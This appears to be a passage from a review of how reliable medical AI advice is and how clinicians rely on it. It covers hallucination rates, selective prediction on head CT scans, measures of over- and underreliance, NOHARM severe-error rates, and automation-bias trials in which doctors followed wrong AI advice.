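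A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful either. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest, 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines most of them. A more capable but cautious model might answer only 40% of the questions correctly and have a hallucination rate of 4%. It would be wrong on 2.4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 does better at any penalty up to about 4, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%. Above that, the cautious model does better because Claude Fable 5.2 loses more points from its extra errors than it gains from its extra correct answers. This comparison assumes that neither model is told the target. If Claude Fable 5.2 can adjust to a stated target, it may be the better choice at every level.

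The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it rewards a model for guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. That is a reasonable standard for a general test of knowledge but much too low for drug doses. Developers can bring the rate down quickly when they try. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older set of questions, without a loss of accuracy.

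### Withholding doubtful results on head scans

A hospital can withhold a commercial AI system's least reliable results, even though it cannot retrain the system to be more cautious. Researchers call this selective prediction. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues tried it on head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that can limit a model's error rate, however the model works internally, by using a sample of cases with known answers.

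An existing AI model estimated the probability that each scan showed a serious abnormality, such as bleeding or a tumour. The researchers' software then labelled scans with a probability above an upper cut-off high-risk and those below a lower cut-off low-risk, and made no prediction about those in between. To set the upper cut-off, the hospital chooses what percentage of high-risk results must be correct, such as 95%. The software tries different cut-offs on a sample of local scans and counts the errors at each. Because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance, the software assumes an error rate near the top of the range consistent with the count, then picks the lowest cut-off that still meets the target. It sets the lower cut-off in the same way.

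In the main comparison, the original model with a single cut-off gave 233 false positives, 45% of its positive results. The new method gave 8, or 5% of its positive results, and abstained on 14% of scans. These percentages imply that correct positive results also fell, from about 285 to about 150. The other abnormal scans must have ended up in the uncertain or low-risk groups, so the method would cause harm if radiologists treated "uncertain" as "not urgent".

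Low-risk results need particular caution. If 95% of them are correct, one in 20 of those patients has a serious abnormality. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which scans a radiologist reads first, but it would be far too high for sending patients home before anyone has looked at their scans. A hospital can set a stricter target, but the system will then abstain more often. In one version of the method, raising the target for low-risk results from 95% to 97% increased abstentions from 8% to 27% of scans.

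The method's guarantee holds only if the sample resembles the scans that come later and its labels are right. Most of the study used labels that software had extracted from routine radiology reports and a senior specialist had checked. When the researchers applied the resulting cut-offs to 827 scans that a neuroradiologist had examined closely, only 89% of the low-risk results in that same version were correct, against a target of 95%. They attribute this to abnormalities that the routine reports had missed. Cut-offs that a specialist had chosen by hand were no more stable. Their positive results were right 92% of the time on one set of scans and 70% on the other.

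### What clinicians do when the AI withholds its answer

Abstention is safe only if the person left to decide does at least as well as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 American clinicians, most of them hospital physicians. The clinicians reviewed cases from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were contributing, and they chose treatments.

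Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, only about 10% of which were correct. About half of the clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28, but still saw the remaining predictions, which were 91% accurate. The table shows the clinicians' results on the 28 predictions.

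| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False positives, among patients without the condition | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment accuracy | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians had lost. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners benefited most. Wrong predictions had cut their accuracy from 72% to 51%, and withholding those predictions brought it back up to 66%. But clinicians missed more conditions when the AI withheld its answer than when they had no AI. Missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms, which could be due to chance, and missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant.

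Overall accuracy doesn't show this change because fewer false alarms offset the extra missed cases. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, clinicians would miss about seven more cases when the AI withholds its prediction than when they work without AI, and raise about six fewer false alarms. If the condition is dangerous and the treatment fairly safe, treatment may be justified at a 10% chance of disease, a threshold that makes one missed case as bad as nine false alarms. Withholding the prediction would then leave patients clearly worse off, if the difference in missed diagnoses is real.

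Clinicians may have taken a missing AI result as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to answer a question about the message's meaning correctly before continuing. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions still displayed came to mind more easily than the hidden ones. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so they may have lost confidence in their first impression. A hospital could reword the message, for example to ask the clinician to assess heart failure separately because the AI result is unreliable, but it would have to test whether that works.

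The study probably overstates the benefit of selective prediction in one way, because the researchers already knew the right diagnoses and could use them to choose which predictions to hide. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some bad ones and hide more good ones. Hiding good ones matters because accurate predictions raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 80% to about 85%. However, the participants were answering an online survey for a $50 gift card, and they might think harder when a prediction is hidden if a real patient were involved.

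### How many cases it takes to show that errors are rare

All these measurements come from a limited number of test cases, and a system that made no errors in testing may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, this 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

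A system that makes no errors in 100 cases could still have an error rate of 3%. An error-free run through the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience would show that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000, which is closer to the targets engineers set for dangerous equipment, takes about 30,000 cases with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

A system that only just meets a standard of 1 error in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of getting through a 30,000-case test without a mistake. A system with about a tenth of that error rate has a 74% chance. A hospital can reduce the testing burden by applying the strict standard only to severe errors and accepting a looser one for the rest, but the test must still contain enough cases in which a severe error could occur.

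The test cases also have to be independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions provide little more evidence than the 300 questions, because a system that has learned a wrong dose will probably repeat it in every version. If 2% of 30,000 test cases concern children, a perfect result on those 600 shows only that the error rate for children is below 1 in 200. The reference answers must also be more reliable than the system, which is hard to achieve when the system is rarely wrong. If specialists mislabel one case in 1,000, most of the apparent errors of a system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases will be labeling mistakes.

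Testing also takes time. A hospital whose specialists could check 100 answers a day would need 300 days to check 30,000. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. An error-free record for one model is only weak evidence about its replacement.

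## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

Testing can show how often a system is wrong, but its users still have to decide what to do with each answer. Much of the research on this question goes back to *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review in which John Lee and Katrina See held that trust in an automated system is appropriate when it matches the system's capabilities. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues credit the review with linking appropriate trust to preventing serious automation failures.

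Those capabilities can vary within one system. If a chatbot is excellent on drug classes but poor on children's doses, a doctor who trusts it equally on both will trust it too little on the classes or too much on the doses. Lee and See therefore also considered how finely people adjust their trust to such differences.

Even people whose trust in AI is well judged may still use it poorly, because they also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. More recent studies therefore try to measure what people do with AI advice in each case.

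### Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the best-known measure of this kind in 2023. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. When the person's first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible results:

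- **Correct reliance on the AI:** the person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches.
- **Underreliance:** the person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person does not switch.
- **Correct self-reliance:** the person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person does not switch.
- **Overreliance:** the person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches.

Two ratios summarise the results. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that the person accepts after a wrong first decision, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects after a correct first decision. Both equal 1 for someone who always chooses correctly between their first decision and the advice. The ratios leave out cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

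Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 neck scans shows a fracture, then sees an AI system's answer and decides again. Her first answer and the AI's are both right on 60 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the doctor is right on another 10, and only the AI on the remaining 20, so her first answers are 70% accurate and the AI's are 80% accurate. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20 scans where only the AI was right, which makes her relative AI reliance 75%. She keeps her own answer on 6 of the 10 scans where only she was right, which makes her relative self-reliance 60%. Her final answers are right on about 60 + 15 + 6 = 81 scans.

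That is only one more than if she had always followed the AI. By using her own judgement, she keeps six right answers that the AI would have changed to wrong ones, but she also rejects five of its correct changes to her wrong answers.

Von Felten and colleagues used the two ratios to study how a skewed AI system affects its users. They asked 46 members of the public to decide from symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on data with far too many dengue cases, and the other on balanced data. Participants' reliance became more appropriate over time with the balanced version, but the skewed version disrupted it. The experiment was small and used invented patients, but it suggests that people learn when to believe a system partly from the pattern of its errors.

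### When accepting bad advice costs more than rejecting good advice

The comparison of 81%, 80% and 70% counts all errors equally. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the doctor suspects a fracture and the AI does not. If she wrongly accepts the AI's answer, a patient with a broken neck goes home untreated, but if she wrongly rejects it, a healthy patient wears a collar and comes back for another scan. The table compares her options when the two errors are equally bad and when a missed fracture is ten times as bad as an unnecessary collar. It leaves out the 10 scans that she and the AI both get wrong, since no policy changes those results.

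| Policy | Right answers | Bad corrections accepted | Good corrections rejected | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost if a missed fracture is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 70 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always follow the AI | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Choose case by case, as this doctor does | 81 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Choose perfectly | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should use her own judgement about when to follow the AI only if a missed fracture is between about 0.8 and 3.75 times as bad as an unnecessary collar. Below that range she should always follow the AI, and above it she should ignore the AI, even though that is the least accurate policy. If a missed fracture is ten times as bad, the AI would help her only if she resisted at least nine of the ten bad corrections while still accepting 15 of the good ones.

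### Why more reliance can look like better judgement

Someone's final accuracy does not show how well they used AI advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) work this out for decisions with two possible answers in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an AI system gives correct advice on 7 of 10 decisions and a person follows its advice on 7 of the 10, the person's final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if they override only the wrong advice, and 40% if all three overrides are of correct advice.

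The same final accuracy can also come from different patterns of reliance. Someone could reach 70% by following this AI every time, or by following it only 40% of the time but never when it is wrong. The second person has a skill that a better policy could use, but accuracy alone would not reveal it.

A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will follow both equally often. If the AI's accuracy is a and the person follows it a share f of the time, the expected final accuracy is

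f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a).

If an AI is right on 70% of two-option decisions, and a person follows it 70% of the time without being able to tell when it is right, the person can expect to be right 58% of the time. Following the AI every time would raise this to 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues show that as long as the AI is right more than half the time, someone who can't tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice cannot be expected to beat it, however often they follow it.

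The same problem affects studies of features meant to improve people's judgement, such as explanations of the AI's answers. Suppose doctors reading the neck scans cannot tell good corrections from bad, so they accept 40% of both and are right about 74 scans in 100. If an explanation makes them accept 80% of both, they are right about 78, and a study that measured only accuracy would count this as a success. But the doctors would be no better at spotting errors, and would accept eight bad corrections instead of four. With missed fractures counted as ten times as bad, the harm from their errors would rise from 52 to 84.

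Such doctors can only choose one policy for a whole class of tasks, such as reading neck scans: always follow the AI, never follow it, or always get another opinion when it disagrees. If they decide case by case, they are in effect choosing at random when to follow it. They can still choose a sensible policy by comparing the AI's measured accuracy on those tasks with their own and with the accuracy the task requires. Many patients are in the same position whenever they ask a chatbot a medical question.

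Researchers also disagree about what the pair has to beat. Schoeffer and colleagues call it complementarity when the final decisions are better than the AI's own. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports an argument by Rodman and Zwaan (2026) that evaluations should test whether a clinician reasons better with AI than without it. A doctor who always followed the AI on neck scans would pass that test, scoring 80% with the AI against 70% without it, but would contribute nothing. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system may only need to compare the pair with unaided doctors. If it wants to know whether doctors should review every scan, it needs to compare the pair with the AI alone.

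### What the person could have known

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios depend on whether each decision turned out right. This can be unfair to a doctor who had good reasons to follow advice that turned out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

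The framework defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. A person can fall short of the ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by misreading the cases and following it in the wrong ones. The framework measures the loss from each kind of error separately.

In the neck scan example, suppose that 12 of the 30 disagreements involve blurred scans, and that the doctor is right about 8 of these. The other 18 scans are clear, and the AI is right about 16 of them. If blur is the only clue available and all errors are equally bad, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on clear scans and the doctor's first impression on blurred ones. They would get 24 of the 30 disagreements right, for an overall accuracy of 84%. Reaching 90% would require information that no one involved has, so falling short of it is not a fault in how anyone relies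 on the AI.

The doctor's 81% is three points below this ideal. She followed the AI in 19 disagreements, and the ideal decision-maker follows it in 18, so she relied on it about as often as she should have. Someone who had to follow it 19 times, but used the blur as well as possible to choose the cases, would average 83.7%. Only 0.3 points of her loss come from relying on the AI too much, and the other 2.7 from relying on it in the wrong cases. A colleague who always follows the AI scores 80%, and the whole four-point loss comes from relying on it too much. Telling both doctors to be more sceptical would help the colleague but do little for her, because she needs to learn that the AI is weak on blurred scans.

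Because the definition is based on gains and losses, it also accounts for the stakes. If a missed fracture is ten times as bad as an unnecessary collar, the treatment threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Even on clear scans, when the doctor suspects a fracture and the AI does not, she is right 2 times in 18, or 11%, which is above the threshold. The ideal decision-maker would therefore keep the collar on every time she and the AI disagree. Appropriate reliance here means never letting this AI rule out a suspected fracture, even though it is right in two-thirds of the disagreements.

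This definition seems better than judging by results, but it is harder to use. Researchers have to know which clues the person had, and how often the person and the AI are right for each combination of clues. They can control the clues in an experiment, but a doctor on a ward also notices how a patient moves and speaks, and no dataset is likely to record all of that.

Ibrahim and colleagues use this and similar work to sort the causes of overreliance on LLMs into users' beliefs about the AI's accuracy, beliefs about their own accuracy, and judgements of what is at stake. A model's confident tone and its tendency to agree with users distort their beliefs about its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a task that one should not delegate as overreliance, even if the output is correct. This fits Guo and colleagues' approach better than Schemmer's, since the mistake is in the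 choice to delegate rather than the result.

### Measures that disagree about the same behaviour

Published figures for overreliance are difficult to compare because studies measure it differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and found no agreed method. Ten used an older approach, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance and any rejection of correct advice as underreliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the advice. The other two used a scheme concerned with how far technology dominates its users.

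The difference is large in the neck scan example. The table applies the two common approaches to the same doctor, assuming she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Measure | Older approach | Schemmer and colleagues' approach |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 14 of 20 wrong answers accepted (70%) | 4 of 10 bad corrections accepted (40%) |
| Underreliance | 5 of 80 right answers rejected (6%) | 5 of 20 good corrections rejected (25%) |

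By the older measure, she has a serious problem with overreliance and almost none with underreliance. But on ten of those 14 scans, she had already made the same mistake herself, so the AI failed to correct her rather than misled her. Schemmer and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how the advice affected her decisions, while the older ones measure how often the AI's errors would reach patients. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a third test: whether people follow the AI more often than it is right. She agrees with it on 89 scans and it is right about 80, so she overrelies by that test too, even though she switches to the AI's answer in disagreements about as often as the ideal decision-maker does.

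Different schemes can use conflicting terms for the same behaviour. When a person starts out wrong and switches to the AI's right answer, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct reliance on the AI. Raees and Papangelis's table comparing the schemes lists the same behaviour as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance approach.

These experiments may also apply poorly to medicine because most or all participants in 20 of the 22 were lay people or online workers, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Some of that variation may come from how the researchers measured reliance. A claim that a new feature "reduced overreliance by half" is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers counted and what happened to underreliance.

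### When the software and the doctor do different jobs

All of these measures assume that the AI and the person answer the same question. Sivaraman and colleagues object that much clinical software does not work like this. It may retrieve information, forecast a patient's course, help a team coordinate, or draft a message to a patient. The AI's output is then one input to the doctor's decision, and the doctor may have no answer to accept or reject.

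Even when an AI system gives a diagnosis, researchers can misjudge how the doctor uses it. Suppose the system wrongly suggests a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctor orders a scan that reveals pneumonia. A study that recorded only whether she took the suggestion seriously would count this as overreliance, even though the patient is better off. Sivaraman and colleagues make this point about well-known studies in which wrong AI diagnoses misled clinicians. In practice, a doctor given bad advice may order another test before starting treatment. A doctor can also follow part of a recommendation, for example by giving the suggested drug at a lower dose.

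The timing in experiments can also be unrealistic. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decide before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions do not include this first step, and that people who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up. A surgeon who asks a chatbot when to stop an unfamiliar blood thinner often asks because she has no answer of her own, so there is no first decision from which to calculate either ratio.

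These objections apply more to the measures than to the idea of appropriate reliance. The chatbot's advice on the blood thinner is still right or wrong, and the surgeon's decision to act on it can still be more or less sensible. Researchers can give the advice to some surgeons and not to others, then compare their plans for the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves want to keep measures of reliance where they suit the task and to make the experiments more like clinical work. A long answer from an LLM can be partly right, so researchers would have to separately judge each recommendation that affects the patient.

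### When to defer, scrutinise or collaborate

Doctors cannot work out an ideal policy for each patient, but a hospital can advise them, for each type of task, to defer to the AI, to scrutinise its advice before acting on it, or to collaborate with it by weighing its answer against their own. The best choice depends on how accurate the doctors and the AI are and how much their errors overlap.

Overlap in errors matters because a doctor who makes the same mistakes as the AI cannot correct them. Throughout the table, the doctor is 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, and only how often both are wrong about the same scan varies. The last column assumes that the doctor still accepts 75% of good corrections and rejects 60% of bad ones.

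| Scans both get wrong | Only the doctor is right | Only the AI is right | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with the doctor's present skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 80% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 100% | 84.5% |

Always following the AI gives 80% accuracy in each row. A doctor who makes every error the AI makes can only worsen the decisions by getting involved, so she should defer to it. If she and the AI share no errors, her judgement, though imperfect, adds 4.5 points, which makes collaboration worthwhile.

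Deferring also becomes the better policy as the AI becomes more accurate than the doctor. Suppose the AI improves to 95%. Only the doctor is right about 2 scans, only the AI is right about 27, and both are wrong about 3. With the same skill as before, she would on average correct one of the AI's errors and reject nearly seven of its correct answers, so their combined accuracy would fall to about 89%. An essay published in *JAMA* in August, as reported by Physicians Practice (2026), makes this argument about medicine in general. According to the essay, where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so adding a human to correct its errors is likely to make care worse.

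The arithmetic supports this only if doctors go on overriding the AI as freely as they did when it was less accurate. A doctor who overrode it only when she was nearly certain it was wrong, say because the scan belonged to another patient, could still make fewer errors than the AI alone. The argument also considers only the number of errors, not their severity. If the AI's few remaining mistakes are the ones that kill people, a hospital may have good reason to accept some unnecessary collars to catch them.

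Scrutiny suits tasks where the AI is less accurate than the doctor, or where accepting bad advice would do severe harm. When the AI disagrees with her, the doctor looks again and changes her mind only on independent evidence. For a disputed neck scan, she could keep the patient in a collar until a specialist has read it. This requires 30 extra readings per hundred patients, and it doesn't catch the 10 scans on which she and the AI make the same mistake.

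Of the ways to use AI, collaboration requires the most from the doctor. The doctor and the AI must be about equally accurate and make different errors, and the doctor must be able to recognise the better answer. These conditions may be met less often than supporters of collaboration hope. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

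*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* examines three approaches that scholars have proposed for when a clinician and an AI disagree, in which the clinician defers to the AI, overrules it, or asks for a second human opinion. The paper finds shortcomings in each and argues for distinguishing between types of disagreement. A disagreement over whether a scan shows a fracture differs from one over whether a frail patient should have an operation, because the second depends partly on what the patient wants. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises the argument of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. A doctor could accept this view and still defer to the AI about the fracture.

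To choose a policy, a hospital needs to know how often the doctor and the AI are wrong about the same cases, which it can't work out from their separate accuracy figures. It can measure this by having its doctors diagnose a sample of cases before they see the AI's answers, then comparing both sets of answers with a reliable diagnosis for each case. It would have to repeat this when the supplier updates the model, because a new version may be more accurate yet share more of the doctors' mistakes.

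## What happens when doctors use AI advice

In experiments with realistic cases, doctors often ignore correct AI advice and often follow wrong advice. How much this matters depends partly on how good the advice is. The most thorough measurement of the advice's quality is NOHARM, a safety test that Wu and colleagues built.

### Severe errors in the advice itself

The NOHARM cases began as questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. The researchers altered details to hide the patients' identities. They kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, after specialists approved each case and its recommended response. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently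 to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

To grade such answers, the researchers had eight LLMs propose appropriate and inappropriate actions for every case, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action independently, and an error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. Another LLM then matched each system's answers to the rated actions. This LLM agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

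The July 2026 version of the study focuses on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical AI tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among the four. Every system did better than doing nothing for the patient, which would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

Someone who does nothing makes every possible error of omission and no others, so the 37% is also the share of cases in which leaving out at least one action would be a severe error. Omissions made up over 80% of severe errors across all systems. If the same was true of the worst system, it left out a vital action in over half of the cases that required one. Doing nothing is a weak standard for comparison, though, because the doctors who asked these questions would normally have done something for the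 patient while they waited for a specialist.

Wu and colleagues rank the systems by a score that weights severe, moderate and mild errors 24, 8 and 1. Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission would be a severe error, two whose omission would be moderate and four whose omission would be mild, for a total weight of 44. A plan that omits only the first action covers 45% of that weight (20/44), while a plan that omits only the last four covers 91% (40/44). Harmful actions also lower the score, but nearly every system lost more from omissions.

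The researchers also tested 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not affect the advice, such as adding an extra item to the patient's medical history. All the systems did worse on the variants, but the drop was smaller for the clinical tools. A system's results on variants of the same case tend to be similar. Judging by the correlations in the paper, the 1,100 questions therefore provide only about as much evidence as 115 to 185 unrelated cases. That is enough to distinguish the best systems from the worst, but not to tell whether a system with a 3% rate of severe errors is really safer than one with a 5% rate.

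Wu and colleagues warn that these percentages are not rates of harm to real patients. The strict grading often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might have left out as beyond the scope of the answer, although the instructions asked for them. Most raters worked at academic hospitals, where practice may differ from elsewhere. The cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or to simple appointments.

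*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the finding that clinical tools do better than general models. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2026, which compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The peer review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* shows that one reviewer of the first draft thought general models probably do score highly on standard tests, but considered the study's design too flawed to support its conclusions.

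Both results could be correct, since a product can be worse at standard test questions and better at listing everything a patient needs. Wording also matters. When Wu and colleagues asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the clinical tools still led. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of product should therefore test them on questions its own doctors ask, in the doctors' own words. Neither study followed real patients, and Spichak, who covered the dispute for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

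### Good advice that doctors leave out

Wu and colleagues then tested what doctors do with the advice. They recruited 101 American physicians in general fields such as family medicine and emergency medicine, and each wrote a management plan for each of six NOHARM cases. For two cases, the physicians could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For two others, they also had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked, including clinical AI tools. The researchers varied the order and graded all 606 plans the same way as the AI systems' answers.

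The physicians scored modestly higher when they were allowed to use AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Some physicians hardly used the AI. Plans written with AI outscored plans written without it by a wider margin, but that comparison is less trustworthy because the physicians chose when to use AI and may have used it on different kinds of cases.

In the 222 cases where a physician sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, the average was 1.8 messages, and physicians who sent more did no better. GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate in the chat that the physician then left out of the plan. Some of these physicians may have intended to do it anyway without writing it down, particularly if it was routine counselling. But if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did. The physicians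 must therefore have thought of useful things that GPT-5.4 missed. Their errors only partly overlapped with GPT-5.4's, which is one of the conditions for successful collaboration, but they got only part of the benefit.

Earlier research had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians who could consult an LLM reasoned about diagnoses no better, to a statistically significant degree, than those who could not, although the LLM scored higher on its own. The August *JAMA* essay that argues against adding a human to a superior AI relies partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. According to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service, combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. The physicians in the NOHARM trial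 could have been an exception if they had used more of the advice.

### Wrong advice that doctors follow

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in AI advice to see how doctors would respond. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. According to the trial's registration, described in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but ones that trained doctors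 should be able to identify.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six patients, and the flawed advice did not lower scores on the other three, scores on the three patients with flawed advice were about 28 points lower. That would be a large effect for optional advice, which about 70% of participants in both groups consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

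The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than with sound advice, not whether they would have done better alone. Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison in their study of acute respiratory failure and found that wrong predictions left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The first trial used ChatGPT-4o, which is now several generations old, but this hardly affects the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

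Wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors too. Qazi and colleagues did not give anyone the same errors under a colleague's name, so their trial cannot show that doctors are more easily misled by a machine than by a person. Forbidding AI on this evidence while encouraging doctors to ask each other for advice would be inconsistent. But a colleague's mistaken belief affects only the few doctors who ask, while a mistake in a widely used model can reach thousands of patients at once. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues to believe on which subjects, whereas a supplier may replace a model before its users have learned its weaknesses.

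Even very experienced radiologists can also be misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products may be wrong much less often, which could make radiologists even less alert because they would have fewer chances to notice that the product makes mistakes.

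Warnings can help. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three cases. The researchers told half of the physicians how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and showed them a percentage and a red, amber or green light beside each recommendation, based on average accuracy ratings from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights probably worked better in the trial than they would in a hospital, because the researchers had put the errors into otherwise ordinary recommendations, where other LLMs had a good chance of recognising them. If all the models had learned the same mistake from an outdated guideline, the light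 would be green.

### Doctors who keep their first answer

Not all studies find that doctors defer too much. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy (camera examination of the gut). Participants recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer, and decided again. In most settings, the researchers simulated an AI that was about 80% accurate.

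The average gain in accuracy was 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but 3.5 in its pooled analysis. The gain ranged from 1 point for knee scans to 9 for spinal X-rays. When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. The pooled figures imply that they accepted only roughly a third of the AI's good corrections, but also only a sixth of its bad ones.

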